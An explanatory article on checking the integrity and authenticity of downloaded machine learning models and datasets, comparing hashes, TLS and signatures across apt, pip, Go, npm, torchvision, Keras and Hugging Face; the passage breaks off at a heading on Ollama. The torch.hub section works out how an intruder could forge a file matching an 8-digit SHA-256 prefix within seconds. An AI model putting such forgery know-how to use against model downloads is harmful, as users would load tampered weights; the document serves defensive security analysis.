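# Checking that downloaded machine learning models and datasets are authentic, and why hashing and signing are rarely used

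## Hashes, signatures and how ordinary software uses them

Most people who use a machine learning model download it as a file. The file holds the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can take up anything from a few megabytes to hundreds of gigabytes. The publisher, the person or organization that releases the model, puts it on its own server or on a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle that stores and serves models and datasets for many publishers. Users then fetch it with a software library, often in a single line of code. Checking the download means checking both its integrity, that the file has not changed since some reference point, and its authenticity, that it comes from its named publisher. Cryptographers developed the tools for both decades ago, and software distributors use them in quite different ways.

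Suppose a researcher runs a script that fetches a two-gigabyte weights file from a hub. The publisher uploaded the file some months earlier, the hub stored it and perhaps copied it to other servers, the copy crossed several networks, and the library wrote it to the researcher's disk. The file on that disk could be the wrong one because of:

1. accidental corruption, where a failing disk or a broken connection damaged the file;
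2. a network attacker, who controls some stretch of the route and alters the file or redirects the request;
3. a dishonest mirror, a server that carries copies on behalf of the original host and hands out something else;
4. a compromised host, where an intruder has broken into the hub or server itself;
5. a stolen publisher account, with which a thief uploads files in the publisher's name;
6. a dishonest publisher, who built something harmful into the file or swaps it later.

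People often notice corruption because the file fails to load. The other five can leave a file that loads and runs normally. Substituted weights can make a model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses, and some weight formats can contain code that runs as soon as a library opens the file.

### Digests

A hash function computes a short, fixed-length string, called a digest, from a file of any length. Libraries often call the digest a checksum or simply a hash. SHA-256, a common choice today, produces a digest of 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the file is one line of text or a 100-gigabyte model. Changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different digest. To check a download, a program computes the digest of the downloaded file and compares it with an expected digest that the user or the program already had.

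There are far more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest. A hash function is secure as long as nobody can find such files. The Debian Wiki's *All about secure apt*, a guide to package checking in the Debian operating system, describes two ways to attack a hash function. An attacker can look for a collision, which is any two different files with the same digest, and can choose both files. Or the attacker can look for a second preimage, which is a new file with the same digest as a particular existing file.

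Finding a second preimage is much harder than finding a collision. With digests of n bits, each new file has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching the given digest, so brute force takes about 2^n tries. A collision can occur between any two of the files tried, and k files form about k²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely once k reaches roughly 2^(n/2). For MD5, an older function with 128-bit digests, brute force takes about 2^128 tries to find a second preimage and 2^64 to find a collision. Cryptographers have also found shortcuts that produce MD5 collisions, but not second preimages, on an ordinary computer, and Debian added newer functions in response.

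Whether an MD5 digest still protects a weights file therefore depends on who could have influenced the file before it was hashed. If an honest publisher made the file and posted its digest, an outsider needs a second preimage to substitute another file, and collision attacks don't help. But a dishonest publisher can prepare a harmless and a harmful file with the same MD5 digest, let reviewers approve the harmless one and later serve the other, and the digests will still match. A contributor who supplies a file for someone else to publish can do the same. Designers of new systems usually avoid this problem by dropping the older hash functions. For example, pip's *Secure installs* describes a strict mode for Python's standard package installer that rules out MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-224 "to avoid giving a false sense of security", although it still accepts MD5 in one old address format.

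A strong hash function gives little protection against tampering if the expected digest comes from the same place as the file, because an intruder who can replace a file on a web page can also replace the digest beside it. PyPI, the Python Package Index, from which most Python users get their packages, attaches a digest to each download address, and pip compares it with the file. According to the same pip documentation, this check protects only against corruption, because the digest comes from the same remote source as the file.

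An expected digest protects against an attacker only if it reaches the user by a route the attacker does not control. It might be in the source code of a library the user installed earlier, in a printed paper, or in a file a colleague committed to the project's repository. Pinning means fixing in advance the exact version or digest that a program will accept. A user with no independent source for the digest can still record the file's digest at the first download and compare every later download with it, which is called trust on first use. This detects later changes to the file, but if the first download was already wrong, the user pins the wrong file.

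### TLS

Most downloads now travel over TLS, the protocol behind https addresses. When a connection opens, the server presents a certificate from a certificate authority, an organization that browser and operating system makers trust to confirm that the holder of a certain key controls a domain name. The two sides then agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt each piece of data and attach a short code to it. Nobody without those keys can compute the code, so any change to the data on the way breaks the connection.

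A successful TLS download therefore proves that the bytes came unaltered from a machine entitled to answer for that name, but not how they got onto that machine. Cox and Valsorda (2019), who designed the checking system for packages in the programming language Go, counted three parties who could make Go's download command fetch different code tomorrow without being detected: someone who intercepts the connection to a code host such as GitHub, someone who breaks into the host, and a malicious author. TLS protects against only the first. Its protection also ends with the connection, so once the researcher has copied the weights file to a shared drive, a colleague cannot tell from the file where it came from.

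### Signatures

To make digital signatures, a publisher generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. To sign a file, the publisher computes the file's digest and uses the private key to create a signature from it. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the digest of their own copy. Because a forger lacks the private key, users can safely download the signature from the same untrusted mirror as the file, which they cannot do with an expected digest. The same public key also works for every later release, whereas each new file needs a new expected digest.

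A signature has the weaknesses of the hash function it relies on. If an attacker creates two files with the same MD5 digest, a signature over that digest is valid for both. A signature also remains valid on an old release with a known flaw, so a mirror can serve last year's file and pass the check. Comparing the file with a pinned digest of the current release would expose the substitution.

The harder problem is knowing whose key to trust. According to the Debian Wiki, adding signatures "just pushes things up a level", because the user then has to worry about the key instead of the file. In PGP, long the usual signing system for free software, people who have met sign one another's keys, and a stranger looks for a chain of these signatures from a key they already trust to the one in question. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a message to a security mailing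 list, conceded that distributing keys has been a constant trouble for PGP, but suspected that newer systems look better partly because they have given up on solving the problem. Publishers must also guard the private key and replace it from time to time. Steindler (2025), in *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems*, counts both tasks among the reasons why signing software "has never been easy".

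### What each measure stops

The table compares the three measures against each of the six sources of a wrong file. The comparison applies when the user has received the expected digest and the public key through a secure channel.

| Source of the wrong file | TLS | Pinned digest | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption | Only in transit | Yes | Yes |
| Network attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
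| Dishonest mirror | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compromised host | No | Yes, if the user's digest is older than the break-in or came from elsewhere | Yes, unless the host holds the signing key |
| Stolen publisher account | No | Yes for a version already pinned, no for a new one | Only if the account alone is not enough to sign |
| Dishonest publisher | No | Only against a later swap | No |

The first three rows are simple, and much of the disagreement about whether checking is worth the trouble concerns the last three. A pinned digest fixes the version that someone chose earlier, so it helps against a stolen account only while the user stays on that version. For example, *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service* (Holterhoff, 2026) describes a malicious release of LiteLLM, a Python package, that stayed on PyPI for only a few hours but was downloaded more than 119,000 times because automated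 systems installed the newest version. A system with a pinned digest would have kept installing the old one.

A signature does not protect users from a dishonest publisher. The standard example is the xz backdoor. An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent years making useful contributions to xz-utils, a widely used compression package, became a maintainer, and then built a backdoor into the release files. As Holterhoff points out, the attacker signed those files personally, so the signature was authentic. Checking it would only have confirmed that the release came from a project maintainer.

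Ordinary software distribution combines these measures in several ways, and the systems differ most in what happens when the user does nothing special.

### Debian's apt

Debian has the most complete check of the systems described here. Its packages are free programs that volunteers maintain and that hundreds of mirrors carry, and users install them with a tool called apt. The manual for APT 3.3.2 sets out a chain that runs from the maintainer to the user's machine:

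1. A maintainer uploads a package and signs the upload with a personal key. Debian keeps a list of such keys, and other maintainers have signed each of them after confirming who holds it.
2. The archive's software verifies that signature, strips it off, and writes the package's digest into an index file named Packages.
3. The digests of all the Packages files go into one further file, named Release.
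4. Debian signs the Release file with its archive key, and the mirrors distribute the packages, the indexes and the signature together.
5. On the user's machine, apt checks the signature on the Release file, then the digest of the Packages file, then the digest of the package.

One signature thus covers tens of thousands of packages, and apt can download them from any mirror without trusting the mirror's operator. According to the Debian Handbook, the signed file has been called InRelease and has listed SHA-256 digests since Debian 10.

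All this happens by default. If a repository has no signed Release file, apt will not download from it unless the user overrides the setting. If a repository used to have a valid signature but no longer does, apt stops with an error that requires a separate override. Users of a standard installation never handle keys, because the archive keys come with the system and the debian-archive-keyring package supplies new ones.

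Debian took some years to reach that point. Two developers implemented the check in 2003, Debian began moving to it in 2005, and the first change of key, in January 2006, went badly. According to the Debian Wiki, the new key appeared on a website with no announcement and no real way to verify it, and a bug made apt require both the old and the new key when one should have been enough. The keyring package was the remedy. Anyone who adds an outside repository still has to find and verify its key, and there is no standard place to look for it.

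According to the manual, the chain protects against a network attacker and a dishonest mirror, but not against an intruder on the master server or a thief who has the key that signs the Release files. Because the archive strips off the maintainer's signature, the user cannot check who prepared a given package. Tools for signing individual packages exist, but few people use them. The user can verify that a package is the one in Debian's archive, but APT's developers add that trusting an archive does not mean trusting its packages to be free of malicious code.

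### pip and Python lock files

Python has nothing comparable by default. pip's documentation opens with a warning that the installer makes no checks against remote tampering and runs arbitrary code from the packages it installs. Users can add expected digests to the file that lists their project's requirements. A single digest anywhere in the file turns on hash-checking mode for the whole installation, and every package, including indirect dependencies, then needs a digest and an exact version. The rule is this strict because an attacker needs only one unchecked package to compromise the installation. Version 26.2 added an option that makes pip verify the digests it finds and install the other packages without checking them.

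As a shortcut for obtaining the digests, pip's documentation suggests running pip with the flag that requires hashes and copying the digests it prints for the files it has just downloaded. This approach, known as trust on first use, protects every colleague and server that later installs from the same requirements file, but it doesn't protect the first download.

A lock file automates the same arrangement. A tool writes the file, recording the exact version and digest of everything a project uses, so nobody has to copy digests by hand. uv, a newer installer that many Python projects have adopted, includes SHA-256 digests for every package in its lock file by default and compares them with each download, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Verify Dependencies with Hashes in uv*. In version 0.0.5 of the component that holds uv's settings, the default is to verify digests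 where they exist and ignore their absence. pip 26.1 added experimental support for a shared lock file format named pylock.toml, according to the release *Announcement* from PyPA, the group that maintains pip. Two people who install the same Python package can therefore have quite different protection, depending on which tool they use.

### Go's checksum database

Go began with trust on first use and later added protection for the first download. Each Go project has a file named go.sum, which holds the SHA-256 digests of its dependencies as the go command first downloaded them. Cox and Valsorda observed that this protects later downloads of a dependency but not the first, and that developers constantly download new versions. They proposed a public list of the digests of every publicly available Go package, which the go command would check whenever go.sum had no entry.

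Unusually, they define a download as correct if it is the same code that everyone else gets for that version, regardless of whether the author approved it. This definition removes the need for author keys, which are troublesome to distribute, and prevents authors from quietly changing a version after releasing it.

A single list for everyone would be an obvious target. If the server merely signed its answers, an attacker who broke in could sign a false one for a chosen victim with little risk of discovery. Cox and Valsorda considered asking several independent servers and accepting the majority answer, but rejected this because it cost more and still gave no way to detect an attack. They instead chose a transparent log, a record that lets the server add entries but not remove any without being detected. The log arranges its entries as the leaves of a tree in which each node is the hash of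 the nodes below it, so the digest at the root depends on every entry. The server can prove that an entry belongs to a tree of N entries by supplying about log₂ N digests, or 30 for a billion entries. The go command uses them to recompute the root, checks that it matches the root the server signed, and confirms that the new tree extends the last one it saw.

An intruder who controls the server can put a false entry in the public log, where any auditor can find it, or show the victim a private version of the log. In the second case, the intruder must keep showing that version to the victim and to nobody else. The first time the victim's machine sees the real log, the two signed roots conflict, the build fails, and the conflicting roots prove that the server misbehaved.

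The go command has used the checksum database by default since version 1.13. If the database cannot supply an entry, the download fails, since otherwise an attacker could defeat the check by blocking traffic to the database. Using the database reduces privacy, because the server learns which packages a developer is adding, and companies have to exclude their private packages explicitly. A thief with an author's account can still publish a new, harmful version. The database will record that version's digest, and everyone will receive the same harmful code.

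### npm and its registry signatures

npm, the package manager for JavaScript, checks digests by default and signatures only on request. Whenever it changes a project's dependencies it writes a lock file, and npm's *package-lock.json*, documentation that covers version 12, specifies a SHA-512 or SHA-1 digest for each package. The two install commands compare each download with that digest before using it, according to a comment in npm_utils' *integrity.rs*, part of an independent library that reproduces the check.

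The registry, the central server that holds the packages, also signs the name, version and digest of every package. According to npm's documentation, this is meant to expose an attacker who controls a mirror or proxy. The signature offers no protection against the registry itself, because the registry holds the key. npm's staff acknowledged this in an older post about an earlier form of the scheme: "You still have to trust us." The signature also doesn't stop someone who has stolen a publisher's account, because the registry signs their uploads like any others.

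Users have to run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, to check these signatures, and npm's *Verifying registry signatures* lists installing the packages as an earlier step. Until recently, this order was a weakness because a package could run a script during installation, before its signature was checked. npm version 12, released in July 2026, no longer runs such scripts unless the user allows them. The new install-time defaults in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) do not include signature checking.

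### Build attestations on npm and PyPI

Both npm and PyPI have added a newer kind of signed statement, the build attestation, which links a package to the place that produced it. Many projects now build and publish releases through an automated workflow on a service such as GitHub instead of uploading them from a developer's laptop. PyPI lets a project register that workflow as its trusted publisher, so the workflow receives a short-lived credential and nobody has to store a password. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped design PyPI's scheme, explains how this credential is used in signing. The workflow creates a temporary key pair and presents its credential to Sigstore, an open-source signing system that ties signatures to login identities. Sigstore returns a certificate that binds the public key to the named repository and workflow. The workflow then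 uses the private key to sign a statement containing the package's file name and digest. Anyone can confirm that this exact file came from that workflow, and the developer has no long-lived key to guard.

On npm, the package's page shows the equivalent information. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, this includes the build environment, the source commit, the build instructions and a link to a public log entry. The command that checks registry signatures also checks provenance attestations, but again the user has to run it.

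Projects that publish to PyPI through the official GitHub workflow have produced attestations by default since October 2024, and 17% of uploads in 2025 carried one, according to PyPI (2025). PyPI verifies each attestation when it receives the file, but installers do not verify it again. Trail of Bits acknowledged in 2024 that users therefore still had to trust PyPI to serve attestations honestly, called this unacceptable as a final state, and announced work on a plug-in system for pip. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* (2026) reports that the plug-in system has not shipped and that neither pip nor uv checks attestations during installation. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) does not list such a check among the highlights of pip 26.2.

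A careful user can fill the gap by hand, because the pylock.toml format can record the publisher's identity beside each digest. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes a case where this would have helped, in which attackers uploaded malicious releases of a Python project directly to PyPI. If the project had been publishing through a registered workflow with attestations, its users would have seen the identity disappear from their lock files at the next update. A change in the digest alone wouldn't have warned them, because the digest changes with every legitimate release too. But to notice the missing identity, someone has to compare the old and new lock files or write a short program to do so.

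Steindler also credits attestations with helping investigators respond when attackers compromised Ultralytics, a computer vision package, on PyPI in December 2024. Attestations are weakest when the attacker gets inside the workflow. Holterhoff reports that the malicious packages in the 2026 Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which hit both npm and PyPI, carried valid attestations. The attackers had taken over the build systems, so the registries issued their short-lived credentials to the workflows that the projects had registered.

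## What libraries check when they download from a fixed address

Many machine learning libraries include web addresses in their source code and download a file from one of them when the user asks for a model or dataset by name. The source code can also include the file's expected digest, which an intruder on the file server cannot change, so digest checking works well here. Some libraries check the full digest by default, while others check only part of it, or check nothing unless the caller asks.

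### One call in PyTorch

PyTorch is among the most widely used machine learning frameworks, and torchvision is its companion library for images. Suppose a user asks torchvision for ResNet-50, an image classifier, with its newest weights. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* and the download code it relies on, the call then runs as follows:

1. torchvision looks up the address of the weights, which ends in the file name resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth. The eight characters after the hyphen are the start of the file's SHA-256 digest.
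2. It passes the address to torch.hub, PyTorch's download module, with an option named `check_hash` turned on.
3. torch.hub looks in its cache folder for a file of that name. If it finds one, it goes straight to step 8.
4. It extracts the characters 11ad3fa6 from the file name.
5. It downloads the file, about 98 megabytes, in small pieces. Each piece goes both into a temporary file and into a running SHA-256 computation, so checking does not require a second pass over the file.
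6. It compares the first eight characters of the finished digest with the expected ones. If they differ, it deletes the temporary file and stops with an error that shows both values.
7. If they match, it moves the temporary file to its permanent name in the cache.
8. It loads the file, and torchvision puts the weights into the model.

torchvision's model functions all request the check, but torch.hub does not make it by default. In PyTorch's source code from around version 2.6, released in January 2025, the function that does the downloading, `load_state_dict_from_url`, has `check_hash` set to false. Other projects that call this function with their own addresses get no check unless they ask for one. The function reads the length that the server announces for the file, but uses it only to draw the progress bar, so it doesn't confirm that the whole file arrived either.

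Even torchvision's own weights can be downloaded without being checked. Users who want only the weights, not a finished model, can call a method named `get_state_dict`. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models._api* shows that this method only passes on the options it receives, so the check stays off unless the user requests it.

Even when a caller requests the check, torch.hub may skip it. It searches the file name for the expected digest, written as hexadecimal digits between a hyphen and a full stop, and skips the check without a warning if it finds no such sequence. Choosing a new name for the saved file can cause this, because torch.hub then searches the new name instead of the one in the address. PyTorch's documentation asks publishers to include at least eight digits, but the search pattern in Debian's *hub.py*, a copy of the 2.6.0 code, sets no minimum. A file named model-a.pth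 would pass if its digest began with "a", which happens by chance one time in 16.

torch.hub never rehashes a file that is already in the cache (step 3), so it accepts one that an earlier call downloaded without a check or that another program has since altered. On a shared machine, anyone who can write to the cache folder can replace a model for everyone who uses that folder. The replacement could make wrong predictions or run harmful code, because by default this function accepts files that can run code when it loads them. For untrusted sources, PyTorch recommends a stricter setting that loads only the weights.

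An older PyTorch loader used the same naming convention but checked every download, with no option to turn the check off. Its source code survives on the site of Caffe2, a framework that later merged with PyTorch. The convention has since spread to PaddlePaddle, a framework developed by the Chinese company Baidu. Its equivalent function, *load_state_dict_from_url*, looks for the same eight or more digits and also has the check off by default.

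torch.hub can fetch a model's code as well as its weights. Its `load` function downloads a GitHub repository and runs code from it, using the main branch unless the user names another branch or a tag. Here PyTorch relies on a list of trusted repositories instead of a digest. By default it only warns the user about a repository that is not on the list, though a stricter setting asks for confirmation. The list covers repositories, not versions, so a repository that the user trusted last year is still trusted after its code changes.

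### How much eight digits protect

Eight hexadecimal digits are 32 bits, which is enough to catch accidental damage. If a failing disk or a broken connection damages a file, the chance that its hash still has the right eight digits is 1 in 2^32, or about 1 in 4.3 billion.

An attacker, however, can keep changing a file until the digits match. Suppose an intruder on PyTorch's download server wants to serve an altered ResNet-50 file that still passes the check for 11ad3fa6. The intruder makes the harmful change first, then tries different values for a few bytes near the end of the file that don't affect how the model runs. Five such bytes allow 2^40 versions of the file, about a trillion, and on average one version in 4.3 billion will match.

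The size of the file barely affects the time needed to find a match. SHA-256 processes a file in order, in 64-byte blocks, and carries only a 256-bit internal state from one block to the next. The intruder can therefore hash the file once up to the bytes that vary, save the state, and repeat only the last block or two for each version. At an assumed billion trials a second, finding a match takes about four seconds on average, and the chance of finding one within ten seconds is about 90%. At a hundredth of that speed, the average is about seven minutes.

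A dishonest publisher has an even easier task, because they only need a collision, meaning two files that share the same eight digits, and finding one typically takes fewer than 100,000 tries.

Torchvision keeps the expected digest in the right place, and the only weakness is that the digest is too short. This would be easy to fix, because torch.hub compares as many digits as the file name contains. PyTorch could publish new weights with all 64 digits in their file names without changing the checking code.

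### What happened when torchvision turned the check on

torchvision's model functions did not always request the check. The change came with version 0.16.0 in October 2023, whose release notes, reproduced as *pypi torchvision 0.16.0*, list it among the improvements: "Downloaded weights are now sha256-validated."

Before the release, the torchvision maintainer NicolasHug (2023) reported in *Fix weight download URLs* that some of the expected digests were wrong and that people testing the new code had begun to get errors. The digests had always been part of the file names, but torchvision had not been checking them. The maintainer uploaded the weights again under corrected names and wrote a short script that tries to load every model with every set of weights.

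That did not catch everything before the release. *Hash key error while downloading pretrain model called efficientnet*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, describes a failed download of EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier. The call ended with several screens of program trace and a message that torch.hub had expected a digest beginning 3dd342df but got one beginning 7f5810bc. A later version has 7f5810bc in the file's name, so the server had been sending the intended file under a name with the wrong digest.

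A second fix followed in October. A reviewer asked whether breaking the old links was acceptable, and NicolasHug (2023) replied that the old files were still on the server but could not pass the new check because their names contained wrong digests. According to the forum thread, versions 0.16.1 and later work, but one participant was still getting the error in January 2024, on a course where other students had the same problem.

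There had been no attack, but users could not have known that, because a wrong expected digest and a substituted file produce the same error message and users had no other copy of the digest to consult. The sensible response was to stop and wait for a new version of torchvision, but some people removed the check instead. One application on Hugging Face replaces torchvision's `get_state_dict` method with a version that discards the `check_hash` option, probably to get past an error of this kind. The application uses only one EfficientNet model, but all of torchvision's weights share that method, so the patch turns off the check for any other torchvision model the program might load.

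### MD5 in torchvision's datasets

torchvision checks datasets with separate code that uses full MD5 digests. Much of this design goes back to an issue from 2018, listed by Good First Issue (2018), which proposed moving the download code of the built-in datasets into shared functions so that people could reuse it for their own. The proposal was to check MD5 digests "if it is provided", and the digest has remained optional. In the code of torchvision 0.14.1, held by Debian, a file with no expected digest passes as long as it exists.

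A copy of the download function on DagsHub, a site that hosts machine learning projects, shows that the function first hashes any existing file and skips the download if the digest is right. Cached dataset archives are therefore rechecked, unlike cached weights. If the file is missing or its digest is wrong, the function downloads it, hashes the new copy and stops with the error "File not found or corrupted" if that digest is wrong.

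Unusually, the same function retries a failed https download over plain http, which has none of the protection of TLS. A network attacker can trigger this by blocking the encrypted connection, and can then send any file. The function detects the substitution only if the dataset has an expected MD5 digest.

torchvision's maintainers make no security claims for MD5. Some government and corporate computers follow FIPS, a set of US security standards, and refuse to run MD5 for cryptographic purposes. torchvision's datasets did not work on such machines, because the library uses MD5 throughout. The maintainers solved this by marking the computation as not being for security, and the release notes collected by Safety CLI describe the change in those terms. The tests for version 0.24.1 in Debian's *test_datasets_utils.py* still use MD5.

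The check on datasets would stop an intruder that the check on weights would not. To replace an existing dataset archive, an intruder on its server must find a different file with the same 128-bit digest (a second preimage). At a billion trials a second, brute force would take about 10^22 years. Matching the eight SHA-256 digits used to check weights would take about four seconds. Someone could still prepare two files with the same 128-bit digest in advance, which is a real possibility when a dataset is assembled from many people's submissions. A full SHA-256 digest would prevent this with no extra effort for the user.

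Some torchvision developers wanted to make that change. Tonic, a library of datasets from event cameras and similar sensors, includes an SHA-256 function modelled on experimental torchvision code, with a note that torchvision strongly recommends the switch. But Tonic's main download module, which its developers call "shamelessly copied" from torchvision, comes from the older design. A popular library's defaults can persist this way in other libraries whose developers never considered them separately.

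### Other libraries

Other widely used loaders make different choices. The details below come from releases of late 2024, and later releases may differ.

OpenAI's loaders for CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, resemble torchvision's but avoid its main weakness. Each model's address includes a folder named with all 64 digits of the file's SHA-256 digest. The loader always checks the file against this digest, and it hashes a cached file again each time the user loads the model by name. For the largest Whisper model, this means hashing about three gigabytes at every load. If the cached file doesn't match, the loader gives a warning and downloads it again. If the new download doesn't match either, the loader stops with an error.

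Keras, a framework that can run on top of TensorFlow or PyTorch, has a general download function called `get_file`. It checks a file only if the caller supplies an expected digest, which can be SHA-256 or MD5. It also checks any cached copy against that digest. Keras supplies digests for most of its own models and datasets, using MD5 for its standard image classifiers and SHA-256 for the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. As with torch.hub, people who use the function for their own files have to know about the option.

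TensorFlow Datasets keeps the expected SHA-256 digest and size of each file in text files that come with the library. A mismatch stops the download. The library accepts a file with no recorded digest unless the user turns on a setting that requires one. When the library finds a file it downloaded earlier, it relies on the digest it recorded at the time and does not hash the file again.

scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning, writes a SHA-256 digest for each of its downloadable datasets into its source code and always compares it. Several of its fetchers then convert the data into a more convenient form, delete the original and load the converted copy from then on, with no check. One fetcher works differently because it serves thousands of datasets from OpenML, a public repository. It takes an MD5 digest from OpenML's own description of the dataset, so an intruder at OpenML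 could change the digest together with the data.

NLTK, a library for processing text, has the same problem because its downloader gets each package's MD5 digest from an index file on the server that holds the data. In version 3.9.1, the downloader uses this digest to decide whether a copy already on the disk is up to date, but does not check a newly downloaded file against it before unpacking the file.

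Pooch is a small library that other scientific Python packages, including SciPy and scikit-image, use to fetch their sample data. Developers ship a registry inside their package that lists each file name with its expected digest. Users request files by name, and Pooch fetches only files listed in the registry. It hashes the cached copy, downloads the file if that copy is missing or doesn't match its digest, and checks the download's hash before moving it into place. The digests are SHA-256 unless the developer chooses another function. To skip the check, developers must explicitly leave the digest blank.

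Pooch also has a function for fetching a single file without a registry. If the user has no digest for the file, the function relies on trust on first use. It downloads the file and prints its SHA-256 digest, which the user can paste into the program to check later downloads.

| Loader | Hash function | Source of the expected digest | Check on by default? | Result of a mismatch after download | Rehashes cached copy? |
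|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torch.hub weight loader, about 2.6 | SHA-256, often only 8 of 64 digits | File name | No | Error, file deleted | No |
| torchvision weights, 0.16.0 and later | SHA-256, 8 digits | File name in the library's code | Yes, through the model functions | Error, file deleted | No |
| torchvision datasets | MD5 | Library's code | Yes, if the dataset has a digest | Error | Yes, when the download function runs |
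| Keras 3 `get_file` | SHA-256 or MD5 | Caller | No, but most built-in models and datasets supply a digest | Error | Yes, if the caller supplies a digest |
| TensorFlow Datasets 4.9 | SHA-256 | Text files in the library | Yes, if the file has a recorded digest | Error | No |
| scikit-learn 1.6, built-in datasets | SHA-256 | Library's code | Yes | Error | Original file yes, converted copy no |
| NLTK 3.9.1 downloader | MD5 | Index on the data server | Only for files already on disk | No check at this point | Yes, when the downloader runs |
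| OpenAI's CLIP and Whisper | SHA-256 | Address in the library's code | Yes | Error | Yes |
| Pooch 1.8 with a registry | SHA-256 unless the developer changes it | Registry inside the package | Yes | Error, file deleted | Yes |

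## What is checked when files come from a model hub

A library that downloads from a few fixed addresses can list the expected digests in its source code. A model hub's client (the program that does the downloading) can't, because publishers keep adding and changing files after the user installs it. It has to get the expected digests from the hub instead. Hugging Face's hub provides a full SHA-256 digest for every large file. Its Python client uses this digest to name the file on disk, but in an ordinary download it never checks that the file matches.

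### One download from Hugging Face

Hugging Face keeps models and datasets in repositories managed by git, the version control system most programmers use for source code. Each saved state of a repository is a commit, which git names with a 40-digit identifier computed from the contents. A branch is a name, such as "main", that points to one commit and moves when the publisher adds another. Large files are stored outside git, and the repository holds a short text file, called a pointer, in place of each one. According to Hugging Face's *xet documentation*, uploaders should create the pointer from the SHA-256 digest of the large file's contents.

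Suppose a program asks for a model's weights file without naming a revision. In huggingface_hub, the Python client, as it stood after version 1.18.0 of June 2026, the download runs as follows:

1. The client fills in "main" as the revision.
2. It asks the hub about the file. The reply gives the commit that main points to, the file's size, a download address and an identifier called the ETag. For a large file the ETag is the SHA-256 digest, and for a small file kept in git it is git's own SHA-1 digest.
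3. The client looks in its cache for a file named with that ETag. If it finds one, it goes to step 7 without hashing it.
4. It downloads the file into a new temporary file, either over ordinary HTTPS or through Xet, Hugging Face's newer storage system.
5. On the HTTPS route, it compares the number of bytes received with the size from step 2. If they differ, it stops with the error "Consistency check failed".
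6. It moves the temporary file into the cache and names it with the ETag.
7. In a folder named after the commit, it creates a link from the file's usual name to the stored copy.

*Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, a Hugging Face documentation page, shows a small language model's 321-megabyte weights file stored under a 64-digit name beginning 403450e2. According to the page, each file's name is its hash, but the client copied this name from the hub's reply, so a different file of the same length would get the same name.

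Before version 1.0, the check also compared only file sizes, as shown in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, a copy of the older code. Comparing sizes catches incomplete downloads. In *OSError*, superbigtree reported that one part of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had 1,295,450,257 bytes instead of 4,781,917,964 because the disk was full.

According to the release notes for Hugging Face's *huggingface-hub 1.18.0*, file locks have no effect on some storage systems common in computing clusters, so several processes could write to the same unfinished download and silently corrupt the cache. The release fixed this by giving each download its own temporary file. A digest check would have detected the damaged files whatever the cause.

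The size check offers almost no protection against an attacker. A weights file stores a fixed number of values at a fixed precision, so an attacker can change any of them without changing the file's length.

During a download, the client computes a SHA-256 digest in only one situation. If the user downloads into a folder of their own, and that folder already contains a large file of the same name with no record of its origin, the client hashes the existing file and compares the digest with the ETag. If they match, the client skips the download. If they differ, it downloads a new copy but does not hash it. The download function has no option for supplying an expected digest. An independent client for the programming language Elixir added such an option in January 2026.

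### Downloads through Xet

Xet has been the standard way the Hugging Face client moves large files since version 1.0, announced in *huggingface_hub v1.0*. According to *XET* (Denis, 2026), a draft specification of the protocol, Xet splits each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and chooses the boundaries based on the content, so inserting a few bytes changes only the chunks nearby. It computes a 256-bit digest of each chunk with the BLAKE3 hash function. It then combines the chunk digests in a tree, much as Go's checksum database does with its entries, and derives the file's Xet hash from the root. Identical chunks need storing only once, even if they belong to different models.

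To download a file, the client sends the file's Xet hash to the storage server. The server returns an ordered list of chunk ranges with short-lived addresses, and the client fetches the chunks, decompresses them and joins them. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires the client to check the decompressed length of every range and reject the file if any length is wrong. It doesn't mention comparing hashes, and Denis recommends verifying them "when possible" but doesn't require it.

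Hugging Face's official Xet software, *xet-data 1.5.2*, includes a function that splits a local file into chunks again and recomputes its Xet hash. The code comments list verifying downloads among the function's uses, but a program has to call it separately, and huggingface_hub does not call it after a download. The documented check therefore still compares length, although Xet has a digest for every chunk.

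### Checking on request with `hf cache verify`

In October 2025 the huggingface_hub developer hanouticelina (2025) proposed a command that checks downloaded files against the hub's digests, and the client now includes it. For example, `hf cache verify deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-OCR` checks a downloaded copy of the text recognition model DeepSeek-OCR. The command fetches the hub's list of files for the revision being checked, computes the SHA-256 digest of each large local file and the git SHA-1 digest of each small one, and reports any files whose digests differ from the hub's.

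The first draft checked every cached revision of a repository. A reviewer suggested checking one revision at a time and supporting ordinary folders as well as the cache. The reviewer also argued that missing files should only cause a warning, because people often download only part of a repository. Users who want a complete copy can add an option that treats missing files as errors, and another option does the same for local files that are not on the hub.

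The command can detect a file damaged by a failing disk or altered in a shared cache. But it gets the expected digests from the hub when it runs, so it cannot detect a bad copy from an intruder who still controls the hub's records. Once Hugging Face has removed the intruder and restored the records, the command will detect the bad copy.

### The datasets library

Hugging Face's datasets library, which downloads datasets and prepares them for training, has its own checks on top of those in huggingface_hub. In releases up to 4.0, from July 2025, an option named `verification_mode` has three settings:

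- `all_checks` compares the number of downloaded files and their SHA-256 digests with recorded values, and also checks the prepared data.
- `basic_checks`, the default, checks the prepared data, for example whether the training set has the expected number of examples, but not the downloaded files.
- `no_checks` turns everything off.

According to the documentation, the library skips full checks by default because they would slow down the first download and preparation of a dataset. Until early 2023, it compared digests by default. Users often got checksum errors when an outside host had updated a file or returned an error page instead of the data, and a common remedy was to turn verification off.

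Even `all_checks` does not guarantee a digest check, because the library needs recorded digests to compare against. Older datasets kept these in a separate information file. Newer ones keep this information at the top of their description page, in a format that omits the digests. For these datasets, the library logs that it cannot verify the checksums, then continues.

### Ollama

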